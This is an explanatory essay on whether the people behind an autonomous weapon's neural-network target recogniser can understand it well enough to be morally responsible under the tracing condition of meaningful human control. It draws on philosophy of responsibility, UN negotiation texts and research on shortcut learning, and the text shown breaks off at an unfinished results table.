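# Can anyone understand a neural-network target recogniser well enough to answer for it?

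## What does the tracing condition ask of the people behind a weapon?

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has launched it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) listed Britain, Israel and Norway among the states that already deployed such weapons. These weapons can recognise targets with a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

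Critics object that machines cannot draw the distinctions that the laws of war demand, such as the one between a fighter and a civilian, and some add that leaving a killing to a machine is wrong in itself. A further objection is that if the weapon kills the wrong people, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible, although it seems that somebody should be. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The responsibility in question is moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates this from merely causal responsibility, which a rockfall can have for a death even though nobody can hold the rocks to account.

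The usual answer to the worry is the principle of meaningful human control, which means the kind of control that keeps people morally responsible for what a system does. Diplomats have long used the phrase, mostly in meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. In November 2026 the treaty's 128 member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, with the United States and Russia among the opponents, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The states gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) responded by repeating its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

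People agreed on the phrase "meaningful human control" well before they agreed on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply a detailed theory of it because, they argued, policy-makers and engineers lacked one and so could not tell which laws or designs should follow from it.

### Why a human in the loop is not enough

The simplest proposal is to keep a human "in the loop", so that a person approves each attack. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the diplomats, explained why this is not enough. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. But a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not control the attack in a substantive sense either.

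Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that someone can be present and able to influence part of the process, but not the parts that matter most morally. Someone can also intentionally make a real causal difference to an attack and still lack control, because they have no way to appreciate what the system can really do. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A state that names an officer as the responsible person without giving that officer any of these may end up with a rule that is unfair and difficult for courts to enforce.

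A human may not need to be present at the moment of attack either. Some legal scholars and ethicists insist on a human decision shortly before every attack. Others reply that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an outcome from far away and long in advance. But they deny that existing procedures guarantee such control, because an officer with an official duty to assess a weapon may still be unable to assess it.

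### Guidance control

They looked for a better account of control in the debate about free will. Libertarians in that debate (the term is unrelated to politics here) believe that people are responsible because they have a special power to act that escapes ordinary causes. Machines have no such power, so on this view handing a decision to a machine seems to end responsibility for it. Compatibilists think that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes, provided that they have the right kind of control. On this view, people can act through machines and still answer for the result.

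The compatibilist theory they chose comes from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in "Moral Responsibility for Actions", a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires the action to come from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. "Mechanism" here means whatever process leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit.

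A mechanism responds to reasons if, across a broad enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who sees someone in the street who needs help. The person knows they ought to go out, but the phobia keeps them inside. Because the mechanism behind their behaviour does not respond to this reason, they are not fully responsible for failing to help.

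Ownership is separate from responsiveness to reasons, because a brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons that are somebody else's. Fischer and Ravizza say that people must take responsibility for a mechanism to make it their own. They must see that their decisions have effects in the world and that others may react to them morally because of those effects, and they must base both views on suitable evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random and chooses it anyway, so they cannot afterwards blame the outcome on the coin.

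Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they adapt the two requirements to fit. Reasons-responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if they changed. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this with the mercury in a thermometer, which responds to changes in temperature but not in humidity. Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which is the harder of the two to meet with a neural network.

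### From the drunk driver to the weapon

"Tracing" is an older term in moral philosophy. A man drinks all evening, drives home and hits a pedestrian. By then he is too drunk to control the car or weigh reasons, so by the usual tests he is not responsible for what he does at the wheel. Hardly anyone accepts that as an excuse. The usual explanation is that his responsibility traces back to an earlier moment, when he was sober and chose to drink although he knew he would drive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this responsibility derivative, meaning that the person fails some condition for responsibility at the time of the act but met the conditions at a suitable earlier time. Tracing can also clear someone. If the driver was impaired because a stranger slipped a drug into his tea, the stranger is responsible.

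The explanation works only if the sober man knew enough. Fischer and Tognazzini, in *Truth About Tracing*, require that the person had sufficient control at the earlier moment and could reasonably be expected to know the likely results. Drunk driving is an easy case because everybody knows, or should know, what alcohol does to a driver. The philosopher Manuel Vargas has argued that in many other cases, people trace responsibility back to an earlier choice whose results the person could not have foreseen. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, offers two ways to answer Vargas and concludes that a closer look at what responsible people need to know makes tracing much less troublesome. Both sides agree that knowledge at the earlier time matters, and a new weapon is far less familiar than alcohol.

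The drunk driver case also involves only one person, and no intelligent machine plays a part between his choice and the crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore extend tracing to cases that involve several people and cases in which machines help cause the outcome. Their example is a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system, though he can override it. Suppose the system steers him wrong and he can't correct it in time. His responsibility may still trace back to an earlier failure if he neglected to check beforehand, or have someone check for him, whether this cockpit would let him do what he ought to do, when he could have done so.

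No pilot can check everything, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he did his part and they did not do theirs, responsibility traces to them instead of him. It may trace to designers who did not properly understand their own system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw a duty from this that bears directly on neural networks. Because users must examine a system before they trust it, its designers must not make that examination impossible or unduly hard.

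The tracing condition itself then reads as follows. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system there must be at least one who

- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world; and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may have "legitimate moral reactions" toward them, because of those effects and because of their own role.

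The tracing condition clearly derives from ownership. Half (a), the understanding requirement, carries over the agent's grasp of effects, and half (b) carries over the agent's grasp of how others may react. Fischer and Ravizza's demand for suitable evidence has no separate clause. It is presumably implied by the word "proper", since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a proper technical and moral understanding, and a lucky guess about a weapon's abilities would hardly count. They also want both halves in the same person, so it isn't enough for a programmer to know the weapon's limits while a commander takes the blame.

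The words "or is in a position to understand" extend half (a) to people who were careless. An officer who never opened the test report cannot plead ignorance of its contents, just as the driver cannot plead that he never thought about alcohol. But a person is in a position to understand something only if they could have come to understand it. If no amount of diligence would have revealed how the system behaves, no officer satisfies half (a), whether or not they looked.

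For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the harm before it happens, which is "much more than" finding a culprit. A general who signs a form accepting all blame would give the courts somebody to punish, but the signature would not protect anyone on the ground if the general has no idea when the weapon fails.

Diplomats have arrived at something close to half (a). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group, directed states to ensure an understanding of the capabilities, limits and anticipated effects of these weapons. It specified the means, realistic testing and training, more clearly than it specified who must understand what. A later draft also required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, properties that would make the weapons easier to understand.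 In a working paper of August 2026, the ICRC defended that passage as a way of putting the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final report of September 2026 contains none of those four terms, as Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) recounts. Even so, when the group's chair presented the report, he said that its safeguards still rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, according to the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

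### A munition that looks for tanks

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The one in this example carries an infrared camera and a target recogniser, a trained neural network that labels objects in sensor data as targets or non-targets. It must attack tanks and leave alone the tractors and lorries in the same area. The manufacturer froze the network after training, so it does not learn in flight. A commander marks out a square of farmland five kilometres across, sets a limit of thirty minutes and orders the launch, after which the munition dives without anyone's approval.

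The munition is still an autonomous weapon even though the commander has chosen the kind of target. According to a United Nations transcript of the expert group's closing session, the chair said that a weapon still counts as autonomous if it selects on its own which objects within a category to engage.

Between the camera and the dive, the munition goes through these steps.

1. The camera produces an image, which to the computer is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. A grid of 640 by 512 points holds 327,680 of them.
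2. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers that it receives by fixed "weights", adds up the results and hands them on. Early layers tend to react to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations of those patterns. These patterns are the network's features. No engineer typed in that a tank has a turret and tracks. During training, the engineers showed the network a great many labelled images, and an automatic procedure nudged the weights, again and again, in whatever direction reduced the errors.
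3. The last layer gives each possible label a raw score, say 5 for "tank", 2 for "tractor" and 1 for "lorry". A standard formula turns these into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1: it raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Here "tank" comes out at about 0.94, "tractor" at 0.05 and "lorry" at 0.02, after rounding. The 0.94 is the confidence score. It looks like a probability, but nothing in the formula refers to how often the network has been right, so it need not equal the chance that the object is a tank.
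4. The software compares the confidence score with a threshold that people chose in advance, for instance 0.9. If the same vehicle stood half behind a hedge and its raw score for "tank" fell from 5 to 3, the confidence score would drop to about 0.67 and the munition would go on circling.
5. Above the threshold, the munition locks on to the object, dives and detonates.

People can read and adjust the threshold. Raising it spares more tractors and lets more tanks escape, and lowering it does the reverse. But the threshold applies only to the number the network outputs, so an officer can set it without knowing what in the image produced that number.

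Suppose the munition dives on a tractor and kills the farmer. To trace this death to someone, as in the drunk driver case, we need a person who knew before the launch, or could have found out, that the recogniser might mistake such a vehicle for a tank in conditions like these (how precise that knowledge must be is a separate question). The engineers know how the training procedure works and which images went into it, but they did not choose the features the recogniser learned. The testers know how often it erred on the vehicles they tested it on, but this tractor was not one of them. The commander knows the farmland and who works there, but knows only what the engineers and testers have passed on about the network. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues observe that the decision process of such a system may be hard to explain and predict even for its programmer. If that is true of this munition,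 it is far from clear which of these people could satisfy half (a).

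## What must be understood, and in how much detail?

Whether the engineers, the testers or the commander can satisfy half (a) depends on what they would have to understand. They might need to know the network's mechanism (why it labels a given vehicle as a tank), its behaviour (when its labels are right or wrong, and how often) or the consequences (what a wrong label leads to on the ground). People can easily know one of these without the others. A tester may know that the munition's recogniser mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a tank, but not where the army will use it. The commander may know that forty farm vehicles cross the square of farmland in half an hour, but not know the recogniser's error rate.

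### What the condition covers

Half (a) covers the system's behaviour, meaning what it can do, and the possible consequences of its use. It leaves out the mechanism, at least in the narrow sense of what happens inside the network between the image and the label.

Other passages in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven fit this reading. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view this commander satisfies the tracing condition, because the attack is unlawful but deliberate. Nothing in the case suggests that the commander knows why the weapon cannot comply. They also borrow a list from Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon. It includes the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, the possible presence of civilians, whether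 the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, how well the software resists enemy tampering, and the training of its operators. They doubt that commanders will manage all this in practice, but only the item about tampering comes close to concerning how the software works internally.

But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write that ownership requires people to "properly understand and endorse the mechanism" behind their actions, and that tracing requires technical as well as moral understanding. If the weapon is part of the mechanism, perhaps somebody has to understand how it works internally.

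The philosophers who proposed the ownership condition did not require that much understanding. People are responsible for what they decide, even though nobody can follow what their own neurons do when they deliberate. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) answered a critic, Michael Bratman, who had asked how they tell one mechanism from another. They admitted that they had no worked-out theory, but said that their approach does not require people to know everything about a mechanism's "inner workings". One of the cases they discussed is Judith, a peaceful woman who attacks a friend after scientists secretly implant in her a strong desire to be violent. Fischer and Ravizza do not hold Judith responsible, because she has never taken responsibility for the process that now drives her. Studying neuroscience would not change that, because she would first have to find out that somebody had tampered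 with her.

Their remark is about how to tell mechanisms apart, so it does not settle what a responsible person must know. But it suggests that the commander would have to know that the munition learned to recognise tanks from examples and can be wrong about new ones, without needing to know how each weight contributes to a label.

Predicting the consequences of using a recogniser requires knowing the circumstances as well as how it behaves. Suppose its false alarm rate, the share of non-targets that it labels as targets, is 1 per cent. Forty civilian vehicles pass under the munition, which looks at each of them once, and no tank appears first. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that the munition dives on a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. With three vehicles and the same recogniser, it is about 3 per cent. Someone therefore has to know the traffic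 to work out this chance, and also who is in the vehicles and how large the explosion is to estimate the number of deaths.

### Is it enough to know how the weapon behaves?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate ownership with a coin toss, which suggests that people can own a result without understanding the mechanism behind it. Someone who tosses a coin cannot predict how it will land, or trace the finger movements and air currents that determine this. They still own the result, because they know that the process is random, what the two possible results are, that each comes up about half the time, and what will follow from each. If that knowledge is enough for a coin, then an officer who knows how often a munition errs and whom its errors will harm presumably owns those errors too.

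A person can be fully responsible for a result and still have been wrong to risk it. An officer who tossed a coin to decide whether to shell a village would be fully responsible for the outcome, and would have acted monstrously. The coin fails the tracking condition completely, because nobody's reasons affect how it lands. So the argument shows that ignorance of the mechanism need not create a responsibility gap, but it does not show that the weapon is acceptable.

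Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, makes a similar case about real weapons. Wood starts with weapons that contain no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, and argues that "the critical value is predictability". Soldiers who know when such a weapon will and won't work, and who act on that knowledge, can use it ethically and lawfully without being able to explain its choices. Wood then extends the argument to opaque AI, whose path from input to output people cannot follow. Soldiers can use this responsibly too if they can reliably predict what it will do, and explanations mostly help its designers.

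The homing missile is an easier case than the recogniser, though. Engineers wrote the rule by which the missile picks its targets, so a soldier's predictions rest on a mechanism somebody understands, even if the soldier does not. Nobody wrote the recogniser's rule, and Wood acknowledges that machine learning may make a system hard to predict as well as hard to explain. If it does, the officer cannot make the reliable predictions that were supposed to make explanation unnecessary.

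Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, distinguishes unpredictable systems, which are hard to anticipate beforehand, from inscrutable ones, which are hard to explain afterwards. A coin toss is unpredictable but not inscrutable, because physics explains well enough why the coin landed as it did. A recogniser could in principle be predictable but inscrutable. Hua endorses a legal test from Alan Schuller that considers only a weapon's behaviour. Under this test, a weapon is lawful if people can reasonably predict that it will comply with the laws of war.

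Hua writes about weapons that keep learning during use, which makes them much harder to predict. The munition in the example is frozen, so the same image always gets the same label, which should make Schuller's test easier to pass. But this only helps with images that someone has already shown to the network, and the munition will encounter new ones on a battlefield.

### Why behaviour may not be enough

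Testers observe a weapon's behaviour on particular vehicles in particular conditions and infer that it will behave much the same elsewhere. This induction holds only while conditions stay the same in the respects that matter. People know which respects matter for a coin toss, and that the time of day, for example, is not one of them. For a recogniser, the respects that matter are the features it uses, so anyone who knows them knows something about its mechanism.

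Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new photographs without a mistake. But it was relying on snow, because most of the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. Someone who knew only its results would have trusted it to identify a husky in snow, and it would have labelled the dog a wolf. Knowing that the program relied on snow would have made this mistake predictable.

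They use the case to explain the tracking condition, drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks wolves only if it labels wolves as wolves and would not label a different animal a wolf if shown one against any of a great variety of backgrounds. Hypothetical cases also pose a problem for the tracing condition, because an officer who wants to understand what a weapon can do needs to know what it would do in circumstances that have not arisen yet, and a test record lists only what it did.

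Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, adapts tracing to scientific research and requires that at least one scientist can trace how a method "works or unfolds" by the standards of the field. Tracing fails if nobody can, although Ratti treats control as a matter of degree. In one of Ratti's examples, a network sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information that got into them. Scientists struggle to anticipate such errors because they often cannot describe what the network uses in concepts that are meaningful to them.

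Scientists care about mechanisms partly because explaining things is a large part of their job. Commanders do not have that reason, so Ratti's version does not automatically apply to weapons, although errors are hard to anticipate there too. For half (a), knowing the mechanism seems to matter because it would help officers predict how the recogniser will behave in untested conditions. They could do without it if they could predict this in some other way or keep the weapon out of such conditions. Otherwise, they understand what the weapon can do only in the conditions that have been tested.

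### How precisely must anyone foresee the harm?

Even someone who knows the recogniser's behaviour well will not know which vehicle the munition will hit. Suppose the recogniser classifies a bus as a tank at dusk, and the munition hits the bus. To answer for the strike, must someone have foreseen that this bus would be hit at dusk, or is it enough to have foreseen that the munition would hit some civilian vehicles, at a known rate?

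Moral philosophers have argued over the same question about people. In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argues that cases in which people could not have foreseen the result leave philosophers three options. They can give up tracing responsibility back to earlier choices, revise the rule that people are responsible only for outcomes they could have foreseen, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

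Vargas's best-known case is Jeff the Jerk. At fifteen, Jeff notices that rude boys seem to do well with girls, so he sets out to become like them, and he succeeds. As a middle-aged manager, he has to tell a group of long-standing employees that they are losing their jobs, and he does it in an insulting way. Vargas supposes that Jeff is by now so insensitive that he lacks the control that responsibility requires. Yet he still seems to be to blame. It is hard to trace that blame to his decision at fifteen, the obvious source, because no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen that it would lead to this.

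Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, reply that whether an outcome was foreseeable depends on how finely one describes it. The young Jeff could not have foreseen that he would fire those employees on that day in that manner, and it would be too much to expect him to foresee that he would fire anyone at all. But he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly because of the character he was acquiring, and Fischer and Tognazzini think that this is enough. People who get drunk likewise answer for what they do later, although they don't know the details in advance. In another of Vargas's cases, Ruben comes home from a football game after a few beers, throws his small niece into the air as he always does, and drops her. Fischer and Tognazzini concede that he could not have foreseen that he would drop her this time, but he could have foreseen that he might.

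The dispute is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates it with the example of John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. Some philosophers, including Vargas, think John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed this kind of injury could result. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt.

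The strict view would make half (a) almost impossible to satisfy for any weapon. An artillery officer does not know which house a stray shell will hit, yet few people conclude that nobody is responsible for the damage. Fischer and Tognazzini's view gives a more sensible result. An officer who knows that the recogniser mistakes about one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a tank has foreseen enough to answer for a strike on the bus.

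Thinking of the one in a hundred only as an "error rate", without ever picturing a driver, would not excuse the officer. In Vargas's version of the story, Jeff thinks of his new character as "cool" and so does not see what is wrong with it. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that Jeff should have expected to treat people badly, whatever he called his character.

Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, objects that their reply depends on Jeff deciding to become a certain way, which is peculiar to his story. Other people turn out badly through years of small choices, and at no point should the danger have been obvious to them. Shabo tentatively suggests that such people may be to blame for the cumulative effect even though they could not have foreseen it at any particular time.

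A recogniser can have a history like this if one engineer chooses the training images, another shrinks them to save memory, a third picks the trial sites, and none of them can tell that together these choices will make it classify buses at dusk as tanks. But somebody must also approve the weapon and somebody must launch it, and the risk of hitting civilians ought to be obvious to both. Shabo's objection therefore makes it harder to trace the harm to the engineers than to the people who approved or launched the weapon.

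### Knowing enough to prevent the harm

People may need to know more to control a harm than to be to blame for it. Suppose testers show two recognisers, A and B, the same 10,000 images of civilian vehicles, and each produces 100 false alarms, a rate of 1 per cent. A's errors are spread across all kinds of vehicle and all hours, while B's are all buses at dusk. The test contained 200 such buses, so B mistook half of them for tanks. An officer who knows only the error rate has foreseen that either recogniser will mistake some civilian vehicles for targets, and can answer for hitting a bus in both cases. But an officer who knows about B's trouble with buses can avoid killing the passengers by launching it at noon or waiting until the last bus has gone.

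Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that there are people able to prevent the harm. For that purpose, the useful level of detail is the failure mode, a kind of situation in which the recogniser keeps making the same kind of error. An overall error rate is too coarse whenever a more detailed one would have changed the decision. Foreseeing the individual bus is unnecessary, because people can avoid launching at dusk without knowing which bus is coming.

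An officer might not know about the buses because they never asked. In another of Vargas's cases, Paulina, on her first visit to Florida, takes her small son to a park, sees an alligator approaching him and freezes in terror. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that she is responsible for failing to save him. If she is, they argue, it is because she should have found out about the local wildlife before the trip. An officer who never asked for the test results by vehicle type and time of day was likewise in a position to understand the danger, because they could have found out beforehand, provided the testers had those results or could have obtained them.

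The quality of the evidence also matters more for prevention than for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Gideon Rosen's case of Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, so he had no good reason to believe it was real. He was right by luck, but that makes him no less to blame. Some philosophers conclude that a true belief is enough for responsibility, while others, including Timpe, require a reasonable or justified one.

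An officer who launched despite a hunch that the munition confuses buses with tanks would likewise be to blame if the hunch proved right. But hunches protect people poorly, because before the launch the officer cannot tell a good one from a bad one. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) makes this point about a soldier who takes a person for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The soldier may be right, but only by luck, since the charity treats fighters too. Devitt argues that the protection of civilians should not depend on such luck.

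### What governments have written

Official texts mostly deal with behaviour and consequences, and are vague about how much detail must be understood. Devitt quotes the UN expert group's 2018 report, in which delegations noted that a weapon's operator would need to know its characteristics, be assured that they suit the environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious and lawful decisions. The mention of the environment matters because an operator could not tell from an overall error rate whether a weapon suits a particular place.

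The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 goes further. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require "in the circumstances of their use". The passage on understanding a weapon's "capabilities and limitations" is weaker because it covers only what states "should" do, though it includes the weapon's anticipated effects "in different circumstances". Under another clause, states "should" ensure that those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly through limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks. None of these provisions requires anyone to know why the weapon picks one object over another. The draft also doesn't specify how finely people must divide up the "different circumstances".

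A later draft included the word "explainable", which would have come closest to requiring knowledge of the mechanism, but the word was gone from the final report of September 2026. The wording was in dispute until the end. According to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the group produced a revised text on 5 June and was circulating another draft of its final report on 3 September, the day before the session closed.

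The ICRC already wanted more than this in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which recommended a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. All three verbs apply to the weapon's effects, so the position is mainly about consequences. But it is hard to explain why a munition hit a bus without saying something about what the recogniser responded to.

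In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, and a 2023 directive applied them to autonomous weapons. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its makers developed it and how to operate it. This includes data sources and design documents, which is more than the Geneva draft covers. But someone can know how engineers trained a network without knowing why it labels a bus as a tank. The British Ministry of Defence adopted a principle of "understanding" in 2022. It requires relevant individuals to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build systems that make this possible. Whoever applies either principle must decide how much detail is "appropriate". Both principles are policy, not law, so either government can withdraw its own without passing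 legislation.

The Review Conference of November 2026 did not settle the matter either. According to JURIST, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the treaty's members decide by consensus, so opponents could block a mandate to negotiate. If the same rule governs the drafting in 2027 and 2028, vague wording will be easier to agree on than precise.

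Half (a) can therefore be read in a weak, a middle or a strong sense. The wording allows the weak sense, but the aim of preventing harm calls for at least the middle one. Before the launch, at least one person would have to be able to say the following.

- On the weak reading, roughly how often the munition mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks, and that people may die as a result.
- On the middle reading, which kinds of vehicle it gets wrong, in what light, weather and terrain, and how often in each. The person must also be able to say whether this farmland at this hour is among the conditions that someone has tested, and how many people are likely to be at risk there.
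- On the strong reading, all of this and also why: which features lead the network to label a bus as a tank, and so what it would probably do with a vehicle that nobody has ever shown it.

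## Why can its makers not simply read what a recogniser has learned?

The manufacturer has no document that would satisfy the strong reading. The munition's engineers chose how many layers the network has and how they connect, and they wrote the training procedure. That procedure set the weights by reducing the network's errors on labelled images, so nobody decided how the network should tell a tank from a tractor.

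The engineers can read every weight in the network, but they would still not know whether it responds to gun barrels. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight networks that recognise vehicles in radar images, with between 300,000 and 28 million weights each. Reading the largest network's weights aloud, at one a second, would take about 322 days.

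### Secrecy, expertise and scale

In her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the scale at which machine learning works.

A recogniser's code is no longer secret once outsiders can read it. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreck of a Russian attack drone and happened to find its object-recognition code unencrypted. Code like this can show which kinds of object a drone is supposed to look for. But if the drone uses a neural network to recognise them, the investigators still cannot read off which features make the network label something as one of those objects.

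People who lack expertise can be trained or can consult a good adviser. Scale is harder to deal with, and extra staff help less than one might expect. A thousand engineers could divide the weights among themselves and confirm that every multiplication was correct, but a single weight means very little without the millions of others. Burrell also argued that training a network settles on whatever combination of numbers reduces the error, and that this combination need not match any concept people reason with.

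*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) draws a different distinction, between systems that are opaque in practice and systems that are opaque in principle. A system is opaque in practice if people could understand it but lack the skill or the time. For instance, engineers who retrain a network every few weeks may never finish reviewing one version before the next replaces it. A system is opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, can understand it. This might be because the mathematics behind it is still unknown, because people cannot identify what its layers mean, or because it rewrites its own program during use. Wood and Rebera think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

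Half (a) only requires that somebody be in a position to understand the recogniser. Opacity in practice is therefore a weak excuse, since the manufacturer could have hired more people, released the test data or kept the same version for longer. If recognisers are opaque in principle, nobody could satisfy the strong reading, however diligent they were. However, Wood and Rebera mainly argue that training fixes part of the program without human oversight, which explains how the ignorance arises but does not show that it must last. The munition's weights are frozen, so researchers can repeat every step from image to label and experiment on the network as often as they like.

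### Right answers from the wrong cue

None of this would matter much if a high score guaranteed that the network had learned the right thing. A small invented calculation shows why it does not. Suppose a recogniser receives just two numbers about each vehicle. The number *t* is 1 if the vehicle has a turret and 0 if it has none, and *g* is 1 if the ground around it is dark and 0 if it is light. The recogniser computes

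score = (*w*₁ × *t*) + (*w*₂ × *g*) − 5

and labels the vehicle a tank if the score is above zero. In the training images, every tank happens to stand on dark ground and every tractor on light ground. All the tanks then score *w*₁ + *w*₂ − 5, and all the tractors score −5. If *w*₁ is 10 and *w*₂ is 0, the recogniser gets every image right. It also gets every image right if *w*₁ is 0 and *w*₂ is 10, although it then ignores the vehicle completely. Because *t* and *g* are equal in every image, the errors give the training procedure no reason to prefer the turret to the ground.

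Testing the recogniser on new images from the same collection would not show whether it uses the turret or the ground, since the tanks stand on dark ground there too. If a tractor drives onto dark ground, the recogniser that uses the turret scores it −5, while the one that uses the ground scores it +5 and calls it a tank.

An engineer would spot the problem at once in a recogniser with two weights, because its two inputs have names. A real network receives only the brightness of each point and computes its own intermediate quantities, none of which is labelled "ground".

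### The network that learned the weather

The best-known example of such a mistake is a story about tanks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a network "allegedly" confused enemy and friendly tanks because many of the enemy tanks in its training images had clouds behind them and many of the friendly ones had clear skies. They cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that the story might not be true. In his version, researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 100 of plain forest, and trained a network on half of them. It labelled the other half perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones.

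Gwern Branwen searched for the original experiment and concluded, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, that it probably never happened. The versions Branwen collected differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the sun shines on the tanks in some versions and on the empty woods in others. In a version told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the two rolls of film came out differently when they were developed, and the weather plays no part. Nobody who tells the story cites a report of the experiment.

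The story that a tank-detecting network had learned only brightness may have started with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier, at a talk in Los Angeles about such a network, he had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen suspects that the talk described a real project at the company Philco-Ford, where engineers worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. One of them, Laveen Kanal, later wrote that the method worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. The engineers had also studied a way of processing photographs that removes absolute brightness, which would have made Fredkin's explanation unlikely. On Branwen's account, people repeated the suggestion until they treated it as a finding, and the reports that could have corrected them were classified.

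Branwen accepts that biased data can mislead a network, but thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger. Engineers now routinely brighten, darken and shift their training images at random. They also tend to start from a network already trained on a million or more varied photographs. A network trained this way would probably not learn to rely on a cue as crude as overall brightness. This is a good answer to the tank story, but evidence from radar images suggests that networks still learn subtler cues.

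### Recognising vehicles from the grass

MSTAR is a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the late 1990s. Each image also contains clutter, the radar reflections from the ground around the vehicle. Networks now label about 99 per cent of the standard test images correctly.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how well a network can recognise a vehicle that has been removed from the image. The images are 128 pixels square with the vehicle in the middle. Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of every image to zero, leaving only a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide, then trained a modern network on 3,671 of these images and tested it on 3,203 others. The network named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared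 with 10 per cent for guessing. Shaya also trained networks on the whole images and on the vehicle alone, and repeated all the experiments with ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle in several scenes.

| What the network saw | Correct on MSTAR | Correct on ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
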